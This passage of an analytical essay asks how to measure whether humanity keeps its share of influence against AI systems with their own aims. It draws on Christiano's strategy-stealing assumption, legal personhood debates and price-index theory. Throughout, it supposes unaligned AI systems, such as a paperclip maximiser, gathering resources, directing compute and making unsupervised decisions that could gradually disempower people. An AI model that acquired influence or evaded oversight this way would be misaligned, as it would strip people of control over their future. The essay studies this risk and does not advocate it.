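# Why different measures of influence disagree about how much of its share humanity keeps

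## What humanity's share of influence is meant to measure

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users want. Researchers usually judge success one system at a time, by asking whether it does what its users intend. Some also judge success for the world as a whole. They suppose that AI systems with their own aims influence the future alongside people, and they count alignment a success if humanity's share of that influence does not shrink.

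Influence here means anything that lets its holder affect how things turn out, such as money, land, computing power (compute, for short), energy, weapons or political office. Because these are different kinds of things, someone has to decide how to add them up before calculating humanity's share. Two people who decide differently can look at the same world and disagree about whether humanity has kept its share.

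In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1%. An AI system is unaligned if it pursues goals that people do not share; the standard example is an AI that tries to fill the universe with paperclips. The hope is that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up going to things that humans like. "In expectation" means on average across possible outcomes, so a guaranteed 99% of the resources and a 99% chance of getting all of them would both satisfy this hope.

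That hope could easily be false, because a small holder who grows faster ends up with nearly everything. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of someone with $100 who hands $50 to a rival investment firm by mistake. The rival triples its money each year, while the original owner only doubles the remaining $50. The rival has 60% of the combined wealth after one year and more than 98% after ten. By then the original owner's $50 has grown to $51,200, so the owner has become richer while losing almost all of their share.

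### The symmetry argument

Christiano's reason for thinking that humans could avoid this fate comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game she considers, any number of players each choose an action and then receive a share of a fixed total. She calls the game "unit-sum" because the shares are never negative and add up to one. The shares may also depend on some fact about the environment that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions by a common plan, which may involve chance.

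Taylor proves that in such a game a large enough coalition can keep a share proportional to its size. For any whole number k greater than one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the total in expectation.

For the proof, suppose the majority splits into 99 groups, each with as many players as the minority. Each group follows the same plan as the minority and makes any random choices in it independently. The game's rules are the same for every player, so each of the 100 groups has an expected share of one hundredth of the total. The majority makes up 99 of those groups, so its expected share is 99 hundredths.

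The majority needs no more coordination than the minority to do this, since its groups act independently of one another, but it does need to know the minority's plan. Taylor points out that this is difficult in the real world, where the best way to gather resources depends on a group's circumstances. A group would have to copy the minority's way of turning circumstances into a strategy, and it is not obvious how to infer that from the minority's behaviour. The guarantee also rises in steps as a coalition grows, so a coalition may not keep its full share. A comment under her post notes that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total.

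Players in the game all want the same thing, a bigger slice. Outside it, an AI that wants paperclips can go straight for paperclips, while humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano therefore adds a premise, the *strategy-stealing assumption*: whatever strategy an unaligned AI might follow to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has an analogous one that gains similar flexible influence. *Flexible influence* is influence whose holder can decide later what to use it for. (A related post, *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, uses the phrase for something else, a property of a single AI system or of the method that trains it.)

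The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. In Christiano's simplest case, an aligned AI makes exactly the moves that an unaligned AI would make, except that the money goes into a different bank account. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, imagines a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes whatever utilitarians value most.

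Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, but says there is no clean argument for it and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build smart AI systems without learning to align them, in which case only the paperclip maximiser can use the strategy "build a smart AI". Others concern what humans do with their resources, such as spending some of them on the present.

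Humans could end up with far more of everything than they have today, but Christiano still has a reason to care about their share. He thinks the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. Which outcomes are possible depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can affect yet. Settling space sooner would bring a little more within reach, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. If the total is close to fixed, what people can still change is how it is divided among those preferences.

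### What the percentages are percentages of

Every step of this argument refers to size. Humans have 99% and the AI has 1%, the humans divide into groups as large as the AI, and each group can match what a rival of similar size does. We therefore need a unit for measuring size.

Taylor measures influence by counting players, which are interchangeable by construction. In the real world, she takes the players to be powerful AI systems, so her theorem is good news if a large majority of those systems share human values. Christiano counts resources instead. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* has humanity begin with 100% of what it calls power, give up 10% by mistake and divide the remainder into nine chunks of 10% each. The post compares this to a hedge fund that loses $100,000 out of a million dollars and splits itself into nine funds of $100,000 each. The comparison works because dollars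 are interchangeable, so anyone can divide $900,000 into nine indisputably equal parts.

Most of what gives people influence does not divide so neatly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power much as Christiano defines flexible influence, as something that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. His examples are money, computing technology and energy-generating technology. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai asks whether "resources" should also cover strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop. Christiano mentions a parliament with obscure rules, in which clever manoeuvres favour one set of values over another. Nobody can save that sort of influence for later, and he doubts that a rival could always copy it.

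His answer to Wei Dai is about what an aligned AI should collect. If its user expects that the things other agents are gathering will prove more useful, the AI should gather those things too. Elsewhere in the same discussion he says that the AI people deploy would value resources in the light of everything that unaligned AIs know about their usefulness. That may well be the right instruction for an AI. But an onlooker who wants to know whether humanity still has its 99% would need those valuations as numbers, and Christiano gives none. (He had no need to: his thought experiment begins with the percentage already worked out.)

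The proof relies on the players being alike, so the problem is more than a missing table of numbers. Suppose one player has a farm and another has a data centre. Swapping their actions would not swap their results, because the farmer cannot use a farm to train a model. The game is then no longer symmetric, and "a group as large as the AI" has no meaning until someone specifies how much farmland equals one data centre.

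Carlsmith doubts that a single scale of competitiveness exists. Answering a question after his talk, he said that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If influence works like that, the parties can still be ranked by a number, but the ranking will not always predict who wins.

### Terms

A *measure* is a rule that turns what each party has into a number. A party's *share* is its number divided by the total for all parties. Some measures count only one resource. Others add several together, giving each a *weight*, which is how much one unit of it counts relative to a unit of another. A measure's *verdict* is whether, by that measure, humanity has kept its starting share, gained on it or lost some of it.

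A party's share also depends on what counts as having a resource. *Ownership* is legal title to a resource, and *direction* is choosing what the resource is used for. Often one party owns a resource and another directs it, as when a pension saver owns shares in a company and a fund manager decides how to vote them. A compute share can therefore mean the fraction of all computing capacity that a party owns or the fraction that it directs, and the two figures may differ.

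Humanity's share of influence includes work done on people's behalf as well as work they do themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children supply none of the labour, but the guard works for their ends. He expects AI systems to outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work in the long run, but says that this alone would not make human values uncompetitive. Money that an AI system earns for a person and uses as that person wants adds to the human share, while money it earns for its own purposes adds to the AI share.

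### A world with two resources

A simple invented world can show the difficulty. Only land and compute matter in it, and its two parties are humans and AI systems with their own aims. For simplicity, each party both owns and directs whatever it holds. The amount of land stays at 100 units, while compute grows from 100 units to 1,000.

| | Humans | AI systems | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land at the start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
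| Compute at the start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Land later | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Compute later | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The starting share of 90% is an assumption. Judging whether humans have kept their share requires only a starting figure to compare with, so how they came to have that share and whether it was ever the right amount are separate questions. Christiano's 99% is the same kind of assumption, and Rohin Shah, in a comment on his post, was puzzled about how the world would get there. Shah usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI systems anyway. In those scenarios, he expected the AI systems to take most of the resources.

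That figure is not in dispute at the start, when humans hold 90% of the land and 90% of the compute. They hold 90% of any sum of the two, whatever the weights. Taylor's division also works, without anyone having to decide how much compute land is worth, because humans can form nine groups with 10 units of land and 10 of compute each, and every group exactly matches the AI side.

Later, humans can no longer be divided into groups that match the AI side. A matching group would need 5 units of land and 700 of compute, but all humans together have only 300 of compute. They could still form groups with more land and less compute and call them equal in size to the AI side, but they would first have to decide how much extra land makes up for the missing compute. The symmetry argument needed no weights for land and compute while both sides held them in the same proportions.

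Humans have five more units of land than before and more than three times as much compute, so they have not become poorer in any ordinary sense. The AI systems have lost half of their land, but their compute has grown seventyfold. Humanity's share has risen by five percentage points when measured in land and fallen by sixty when measured in compute.

A measure that counts both resources gives each unit of land a weight w and each unit of compute a weight v:

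human share = (w × human land + v × human compute) ÷ (w × all land + v × all compute)

Doubling both weights changes nothing, so measures in this family disagree only because they use different ratios of v to w. The table gives every holding in this world, before and after, but not that ratio, so we can't tell from the table alone whether humanity kept its 90%. Market prices are one place to look for the ratio.

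## What each measure counts and what it shows in 2026

A measure that counts only one kind of thing needs no ratio between land and compute. The simplest would be a head count, which is how Taylor measures influence in her game. Outside the game, nobody has a good way to count AI systems. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies, some of which disappear when the job is over. The copies might be seventeen agents or parts of a single one, and the article lists six reasons why it is hard to tell. Copies also cost little to make, so anyone willing to pay for more of them could raise AI systems' share of a head count.

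Other measures count what humans and AI systems have or do, so they don't require telling one AI system from another. Here are six, each written as humanity's share.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | What puts an item on the human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth share | Market value of what people own | Market value of everything owned | Dollars | Legal title |
| Labour's share of income | Pay for human work | All income | Dollars a year | A person did the work |
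| Compute share | Computing capacity that people own, or that they direct | All computing capacity | Operations per second, or equivalents of a standard chip | Title, or the choice of what to run |
| Energy share | Energy that goes to anything except AI | All energy used | Terawatt-hours a year | The kind of machine that uses it |
| Formal political power | Votes and offices that people hold | All votes and offices | Votes or offices | Law |
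| Decision share | Consequential choices that people make, or could block or reverse | All consequential choices | Decisions | Who chose, or who could have stopped it |

### Wealth

Companies own a large part of the world's wealth, so measuring people's wealth requires tracing each company's ownership through its shareholders to people. People also own AI systems, so a model worth a billion dollars adds a billion dollars to the wealth of its developer's shareholders, however capable it is.

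The AI share can rise above zero only if an AI system can own something, which depends on whether the law treats it as a person. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines legal personality in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations that includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued (quoted in Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?*, 2025). The bundle can differ between kinds of legal person. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote, and a legislature could treat AI systems the same way.

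English law currently gives AI systems no such bundle. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, bases its statement on liability for AI harms on this premise, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) goes further by forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, weather, plants or astronomical objects. The same chapter (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so the ban covers the personhood of companies as well as that of humans.

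*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post summarising a report on these laws, counts four states that have passed one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), an Ohio bill, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property and from leading a business.

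Two proposals would move the other way, though neither has become law. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a "non-human corporation", which Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes as a company that AI agents could own and operate, with human shareholders permitted but not required. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that under the bill the company, not the AI program, would hold the rights and assets. But if such a company had no human shareholders, tracing its ownership would never lead to a person. Its assets would have to go in the AI column, or in a new column for things that belong to nobody in particular.

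The Argentine Senate is still debating the bill. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc, said the bloc wanted to require these companies to have responsible humans. Creditors would then know whom to pursue, but the companies would not necessarily have human owners, so humanity's share of wealth could fall even if a named person answered for every company.

Delaware's draft is more conservative about ownership. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the law firm Fasken, explains that an "Artificial Intelligence Company" could operate without directors, managers or employees and own property in its own name. It would need a member, roughly an owner, which could be a person or another company. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* instead describes the AI agent itself as able to own assets. The difference affects how much wealth counts as human. If the company owns a warehouse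 and a person owns the company, the warehouse is human wealth, but it would not be if the agent owned it. Delaware legislators could take up the draft in January 2027.

Arbel and his co-authors propose the A-corp, which is close to the Delaware company. AI systems would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it would hold the money and compute that its AI managers use. If every AI system in the economy worked through an A-corp, humanity's wealth share would stay at 100%.

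So the wealth share depends heavily on a legal convention, and it can miss much of what AI systems can do with money. An AI that spends from an account in its user's name can use the money without owning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without a sudden takeover, suggests that some AI systems may even "effectively own themselves". A wealth measure based on legal ownership would leave those systems out.

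Legal title would at least make such holdings visible. Milei made a similar case for his proposal when he replied to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned that personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Milei argued that once an AI-run company is inside the legal system, the authorities can monitor it, fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. AI's share of wealth might then rise in the same year that governments gained more control over AI.

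### Income from work

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century. Most of the other 40% goes to people and institutions that own companies, land and buildings, so labour's share could fall without changing total human income.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future they call relative disempowerment. Labour's share of income drifts towards zero while people live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income, and AI systems control more of the economy and make more of its decisions. Someone looking only at wages would conclude that people had lost nearly everything, even though household incomes might be at a record high.

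The economist Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, replaces the usual denominator. He defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans:

human economic power = (human wage × human labour) ÷ (human wage × human labour + AI wage × AI labour)

If employers spend $300 on human work and $700 on AI work, Stiefenhofer's index puts human economic power at 30%. But an AI system does not keep its $700. Stiefenhofer says the gains go to the people who own the AI, and he worries about how few of them there will be. Workers and owners are both human, so humans receive the whole $1,000 in this example, and the index tracks how much workers lose to owners.

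The index also behaves oddly when AI labour becomes cheap. Stiefenhofer sets total labour at 1 and calls the AI part of it L. He then assumes that wages move as follows:

human wage = w₀ × e^(−λL)

AI wage = w∞ × (1 − e^(−λL))

Here w₀ is the human wage before AI arrives, w∞ is the ceiling that the AI wage approaches, and λ sets how quickly human wages fall. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, with w₀ = 1 and λ = 3. If w∞ is also 1, human economic power is 0.8%. If w∞ is 0.001, it is 89%, even though AI's share of the work and human wages are the same. Stiefenhofer expects w∞ to approach zero because AI labour costs almost nothing to supply. On his assumptions, then, measured human economic power would stay high until AI did almost all the work.

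At full automation the formula gives exactly zero, because no human labour remains to multiply by the wage. Stiefenhofer's paper gives e^(−λ) instead, which is close to zero only when λ is large. With λ = 0.5, that expression would give humans 61% of economic power even though none of them worked.

Stiefenhofer also assumes the decline rather than deriving it. He starts from a standard formula for output, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which human and AI labour have exponents β₁ and β₂. He assumes that wages equal what an extra unit of labour produces, so human workers together receive the fraction β₁ of output and AI labour receives β₂. Human economic power is then β₁ ÷ (β₁ + β₂), which doesn't change when AI labour is added. It falls only if β₁ falls relative to β₂, or if one assumes falling wages separately, as he does with the exponential curve. The index is a usable definition, but his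 curve is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring *AI's share of GDP* as a category distinct from both labour and capital. This would count income from AI separately from income from assets such as office buildings. It would also require a convention for dividing the value of work that people and AI do together. For example, a firm might sell a market report for $1,000. An AI model drafts nine tenths of it for a fee of $10, an analyst earns $90 for checking it, and the firm keeps $900. AI's share of the $1,000 is 1% if statisticians count the fee, 90% if they count the drafting, and zero if they count what the AI system itself receives.

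### Compute and energy

Compute can be measured without using prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, measures it in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In January 2026 it estimated that the AI chips sold up to then had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The estimate doesn't divide this compute between humans and AI systems, so it gives a total but not humanity's share. It also leaves out ordinary computers, phones and human brains, though some researchers would convert brains into compute too.

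By ownership, the numerator is easy. Companies, governments and other human institutions own the chips, so the human share is practically 100%.

Measuring influence by who directs compute requires deciding how far down a chain of instructions to look. In the internet example, the user taps "Yes" and the assistant decides to launch seventeen copies, each of which needs compute. The user directs all of that compute if direction means setting the task, but the assistant directs nearly all of it if direction means choosing which programs run. The question is more pressing for an A-corp, because its AI managers would decide how to use the company's compute, possibly for months, on behalf of owners who never checked.

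The usual statistic for energy is the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put this at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or around 1.5% of world electricity use. AI used only part of that electricity, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments. The percentage would be smaller still as a share of all energy, including the fuel in cars and furnaces.

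Energy use has the opposite weakness from wealth as a measure of influence. The wealth share counts everything an AI does for its owner as human influence, while the energy share counts all the electricity an AI uses as AI influence. Energy used by a model to help a nurse write up notes serves a human purpose, but it is counted the same way as energy used by an AI pursuing its own goals.

### Political power and decisions

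Formal political power is the influence that constitutions grant. AI systems have no votes, and people hold nearly every office with legal authority. Counting offices raises the weighting problem again, because a village council seat and a presidency each count as one.

Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons. But iProfesional reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original Argentine bill would have allowed AI agents to sit on company boards. That bill could have given AI systems formal authority over companies without giving them any over the state.

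Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about offices that keep their powers on paper. They describe politicians who formally make the decisions but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, for the drafting, and even for an account of what the law already is. Counting offices would register no change. They suggest tracking the part AI plays in legal processes, policy formation and security forces, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. (For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems mainly create.)

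Two proposed economic indicators come closer to measuring how decisions are divided between humans and AI: the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

The first measure depends heavily on which decisions count as "major". Suppose an AI system sets 9,999 prices in a shop's catalogue and the board approves one merger. By a simple count, AI made 99.99% of the decisions, but if only the merger is major, AI made none of the major ones. An index could weight each decision by the money at stake, but it would need another way to value decisions about safety or law, where money may be a poor guide.

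The second indicator is more attractive because spending has a natural unit, but "unsupervised" is hard to define. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI manager that issues digital permits to its copies, such as a permit to make purchases of up to $100. A thousand purchases at that limit would total $100,000. No person would have looked at any of them, but a person set up the company and gave the manager its authority, so an auditor could reasonably record either $100,000 of unsupervised spending or none.

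The argument over Argentina's bill involves the same distinction. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that more than thirty civil-society organisations wrote to Bullrich in September 2026. They objected that a company could operate with a nominal legal representative and no documented human supervision, and asked for documented human authorisation before any significant corporate act carried out through AI. Under their rule, people could block every significant act, so the human decision share would be 100% by the definition used here. We would need further evidence to know whether the people signing had considered what they signed.

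### The readings

Some of the most widely cited figures about AI measure the work it does rather than any of these six shares directly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in late 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code and that engineers reviewed that code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

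Anthropic has also published a figure closer to a decision share. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise that work. Anthropic reported the figure about itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

| Measure | Reading | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | AI systems cannot own assets in their own name in England and Wales or in Utah; Argentine and Delaware proposals are pending | 2026 |
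| Labour's share of income | About 60% of US GDP | Long-run figure, given in 2025 |
| Compute | AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, practically all in human ownership | January 2026 |
| Energy | Data centres used about 1.5% of world electricity | 2024 |
| Formal political power | AI systems have no votes | 2026 |
| Work done: code at Google | AI generated nearly half | Late 2025 |
| Work done: code at Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | May 2026 |
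| Decisions: research at Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26%, under human supervision | August 2026 |

The dates matter because the last figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the energy figure is two years old. The last three rows describe two companies that build AI, and the economy as a whole may look quite different.

Humans hold title to nearly everything because the law lets people and their institutions own things and treats an AI system as one of the things they can own. If an AI did all of a company's work, the shareholders would still own every dollar the company earned. Counts of work are based on who or what produced the output, so the human share falls as soon as people hand over tasks to AI. In the two-resource example, each party both owns and directs what it has, but in 2026 AI systems have already begun to direct some of what humans own.

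People's share of the work can also fall while they do as much of it as before. If engineers still write 100 lines of code a day and AI adds 400, the engineers' share falls from 100% to 20%. Unlike the rival investment firm in the earlier example, the AI does not keep what it adds, which belongs to the people who own the company.

Writing something is also different from deciding that it should exist. An engineer may ask for a feature, let Claude write it, read the result and reject it. Claude has then done nearly all of the work, but the engineer has made both choices that settled the outcome. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap, with Claude writing over 80% of the merged code in May but leading only 26% of the research in August. The two figures cover different months and activities, so the numerical difference between them means little, but the second is closer to what a decision share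 is meant to measure.

Even so, Arbel and colleagues point out that AI systems completing long tasks make countless choices that no human conceives of, reviews or approves, and that this is the purpose of delegating to them. An engineer who approves a thousand lines of code has not chosen each line. If a decision belongs to whoever made it, some of those choices count as Claude's, and so does much of the research it leads. But if people are credited with every decision they could block or reverse, supervision is enough to make all of it count as human.

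## How prices turn unlike resources into one share

Markets produce the missing ratio whenever people sell one thing and buy another. If a unit of land sells for as much as 50 units of compute, a party with one unit of land and 50 of compute is as rich as a party with two units of land. The wealth share is the human share calculated with the price of land as the weight w and the price of compute as the weight v.

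When prices change, humanity's share can change too. Two statisticians who agree about who holds how much land and compute can calculate different shares if one uses last year's prices and the other uses this year's. Economists call the difficulty of choosing between such answers the index-number problem.

### The same holdings at two prices

Since only the ratio matters, we can fix the price of compute at 1 and let the price of land vary. Suppose both cost 1 at the start. Later, humans hold 95 units of land and 300 of compute, while AI systems hold 5 and 700. If land still costs 1, the sums are:

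human wealth = (95 × 1) + (300 × 1) = 395

AI wealth = (5 × 1) + (700 × 1) = 705

human share = 395 ÷ 1,100 = 36%

If the price of land has risen to 200, they are:

human wealth = (95 × 200) + (300 × 1) = 19,300

AI wealth = (5 × 200) + (700 × 1) = 1,700

human share = 19,300 ÷ 21,000 = 92%

Humans started with 90%, so they have lost most of their share at the lower price and gained a little at the higher one. To find the price at which the verdict flips, write p for the price of land and set the human share to 90%:

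95p + 300 = 0.9 × (100p + 1,000)

5p = 600

p = 120

| Price of land | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share | Land as a part of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 395 | 705 | 36% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 750 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 9,800 | 1,200 | 89% | 91% |
| 120 | 11,700 | 1,300 | 90% | 92% |
| 200 | 19,300 | 1,700 | 92% | 95% |

The last column explains the one before it. Humans hold 95% of the land and 30% of the compute, and their wealth share is the average of the two, weighted by each resource's share of the world's wealth. Depending on prices, their wealth share can therefore be anywhere between 30% and 95%. Humans keep their 90% only if land makes up at least twelve thirteenths of the world's wealth.

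Near the threshold, a small price change is enough to reverse the verdict. If the price of land rises from 119 to 121, the human share rises from 89.96% to 90.04%, and the verdict changes from lost to gained even though nobody has bought, sold or built anything.

A calculation at *fixed prices* values the later holdings at the starting price, while one at *current prices* values them at their later price. Statisticians use fixed prices to find out whether amounts have changed, because totals at current prices also change with inflation. If every price in a country doubles, its output at current prices doubles even if its factories make exactly what they made before. A uniform rise like that cancels out in a share, but a change in one price relative to another does not. The wealth share uses current prices by definition, because market value is what things would sell for now.

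A land price of 200 could reflect either a boom in land or a collapse in compute. If we fix the price of land at 1 instead, the price of compute falls from 1 to 1/200. All the compute in the world is then worth 100 at the start and 5 later, even though there is ten times as much of it. Similarly, the price of wheat can fall so far after a very good harvest that farmers earn less from the larger crop.

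The price of compute reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers who already have plenty, not what they would lose if all of it disappeared. Water is cheap where it is plentiful, but a company that controlled a city's entire supply would have far more power than its revenue suggested. Similarly, the AI systems' 700 units of compute could be worth little at the market price and still give those systems a great deal of influence.

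### When a price is a good weight

Economists have a good reason to trust prices. Trade leads people to value one more unit of a resource at its price. Suppose a unit of land trades for 120 units of compute, and a farmer would give up 150 for one more. She buys land until another unit would be worth only 120 to her. Someone who values land at 90 sells until the last unit he has left is worth 120 to him. Once trading stops, both value one more unit of land at 120 units of compute, although they may want it for quite different things and nobody had to persuade them to agree.

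Trade also makes it matter less which resources a party holds today. A landowner who decides next year that compute would be more useful can sell land and buy compute. Wealth in a working market therefore comes close to Christiano's flexible influence.

Prices can combine unlike resources into one share only if everything is for sale, each trade is small compared with the market, and somebody enforces property rights. We can test these conditions with an example in which a unit of land costs as much as 200 units of compute, and humans try to trade all 95 of their units of land for compute. On paper, they can get 19,000 units of compute.

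Humans might not be able to sell land to the AI systems at all. A law could forbid AI systems to buy it, or the AI systems could refuse to give up compute they need. Sales among humans could still set the price of land at 200, which would keep the wealth share at 92%, but those sales would not bring humans as a group more than the 300 units of compute they already have.

Suppose instead that everything is for sale. The world contains 1,000 units of compute, and humans already own 300 of them. Even if the AI systems traded all their compute for all 95 units of human land, humans would get 700 units of compute, or about 7.4 per unit of land. The price of 200 was accurate for someone selling one unit, but humans could not sell all 95 at that price. If we value land at 7.4 throughout, the human share is 58%, and it has fallen.

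(They could also pay someone to build new data centres. But that takes time, and the cost of a very large order could be quite different from today's price for a small amount of existing compute.)

This gap matters for the symmetry argument, which needed nine human groups that could each do whatever the AI side does. With land at 120, human wealth is 11,700, exactly nine times the AI side's 1,300. Each of nine equal human groups could therefore afford the AI side's holdings of 5 units of land and 700 of compute. But all nine together would need 6,300 units of compute, over six times as much as exists. At this price humans again have a 90% share, but they still lack the ability to copy the AI side, which was the reason for wanting that share.

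Enforcement affects both sides of a sale. A buyer pays 200 for land only if they expect to keep it. Suppose buyers think there is a 40% chance that nobody will honour land titles in future. If they care only about the average outcome, they will pay 60% of 200, which is 120, and any further doubt takes humans below their starting share. Humans also take a risk when they buy compute, because the chips may sit in a building that AI systems run. The purchase then gives humans little control over the chips unless a court or a police force can make those systems hand it over.

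Prices reflect such risks only to the extent that traders foresee them. Whether anyone enforces humans' property titles depends partly on how much influence humans have, which the wealth share is supposed to measure.

### Averaging the two answers

If neither the old prices nor the new ones are clearly right, a natural compromise is to use both. The best-known way to do this is the Fisher index, named after the American economist Irving Fisher. It is the geometric mean of the comparison at old prices and the same comparison at new prices, meaning the square root of their product.

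In the example, humans have 395 ÷ 705 = 0.56 times as much as AI systems at the starting prices, and 19,300 ÷ 1,700 = 11.35 times as much at the later ones. The rest takes two steps:

human-to-AI ratio = √(0.56 × 11.35) = 2.52

human share = 2.52 ÷ (2.52 + 1) = 72%

Fisher's index, strictly speaking, compares amounts in two situations that each have their own prices, such as two years. Applying it to each party separately gives the same ratio of human to AI holdings. Human holdings grow by a factor of 395 ÷ 180 = 2.19 at starting prices and 19,300 ÷ 18,090 = 1.07 at later prices, with a geometric mean of 1.53. AI holdings grow by a factor of 35.25 at starting prices but shrink to 0.85 of their former size at later prices, because the AI systems have sold half their land. The geometric mean of those two factors is 5.46. Humans began with nine times as much as AI systems, so the ratio is again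 9 × 1.53 ÷ 5.46 = 2.52.

An ordinary average of the two ratios would be simpler, but the result would depend on which party's amount is divided by the other's. Averaging the human-to-AI ratios, 0.56 and 11.35, gives 5.96, a human share of 86%. Averaging the AI-to-human ratios, 1.78 and 0.09, gives a human share of 52%. The geometric mean gives 72% in both cases. Averaging the two human shares, 36% and 92%, also treats the parties alike, but it gives 64%.

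Fisher's index gives a human share of 72%, the same as we would get by valuing land at about 18, though nobody may ever have paid that price. Starting prices always count for half of the comparison, so the human share in the example stays below 77% however expensive land becomes. Choosing Fisher's index here therefore means deciding in advance that humans lost part of their share.

### Updating the weights as prices move

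The French economist François Divisia proposed a different approach in 1926. Instead of choosing between the prices at the beginning and the end, his index uses the prices at every moment in between. At each moment, it measures how fast a party's holdings are growing:

growth of holdings = (land's part of the party's wealth × growth of its land) + (compute's part of its wealth × growth of its compute)

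Adding up this growth over the whole period gives the total change. This total can depend on the order of events, even though the method seems fair because it counts each purchase at the prices of its own day.

Suppose the price of land stays at 1 while all the holdings change, then rises to 200. Every change in holdings counts at the old price, so human holdings grow by a factor of 2.19 and AI holdings by a factor of 35.25, and the human share ends at 36%. If the price instead rises before any holdings change, every change counts at the new price and the human share ends at 92%, even though both histories begin and end with the same holdings and prices.

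Divisia's method can give a different human share even after holdings and prices have all returned to where they started. Suppose holdings change while land costs 1, which takes the human share to 36%. The price of land then rises to 200, the parties return to their original holdings, and the price falls back to 1. The method counts the original changes at a land price of 1 and their reversal at a price of 200, so the two don't cancel. It now puts the human share at 31%, although humans again hold 90% of the land and 90% of the compute.

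Nobody records prices at every instant, so statisticians approximate Divisia's index in steps. One common method, the Törnqvist index, averages each resource's part of a party's wealth at the beginning and end of a step. Treating the whole period as a single step gives humans 73%, close to Fisher's figure. Shorter steps follow the actual history more closely, but they also make the result depend more on that history.

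The path doesn't matter if a party always chooses its holdings by the same tastes and would hold twice as much of everything if it were twice as rich. Those assumptions may be tolerable for a country's consumer spending over a few years, but they are strange ones to make about AI systems whose developers keep retraining them, or about people who are still finding out what compute can do.

A measure of influence today should reflect what the parties can do today, so two worlds with the same holdings, prices and laws should get the same answer, even if they arrived there by different paths. A party that bought compute when it was expensive gave up more for it, but that doesn't change what the party can do with it now.

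### Comparing more than two

Fisher's index works reasonably well for comparing two countries. In *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes* (*Econometrica*, 2002), Van Veelen proved that no method, including any extension of Fisher's index, can compare three or more countries without giving up a property that seems essential. A "volume" here is an amount of goods with the effect of price differences removed.

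The theorem concerns methods that take every country's prices and quantities and give each country a number, with a higher number meaning more consumption overall. Van Veelen asks such a method to meet four requirements:

- Continuity: if one country ranks above another, a small enough change in prices or quantities doesn't reverse them.
- Dependence on prices: prices affect at least some rankings, so that no method that ignores prices would always rank the countries in the same way.
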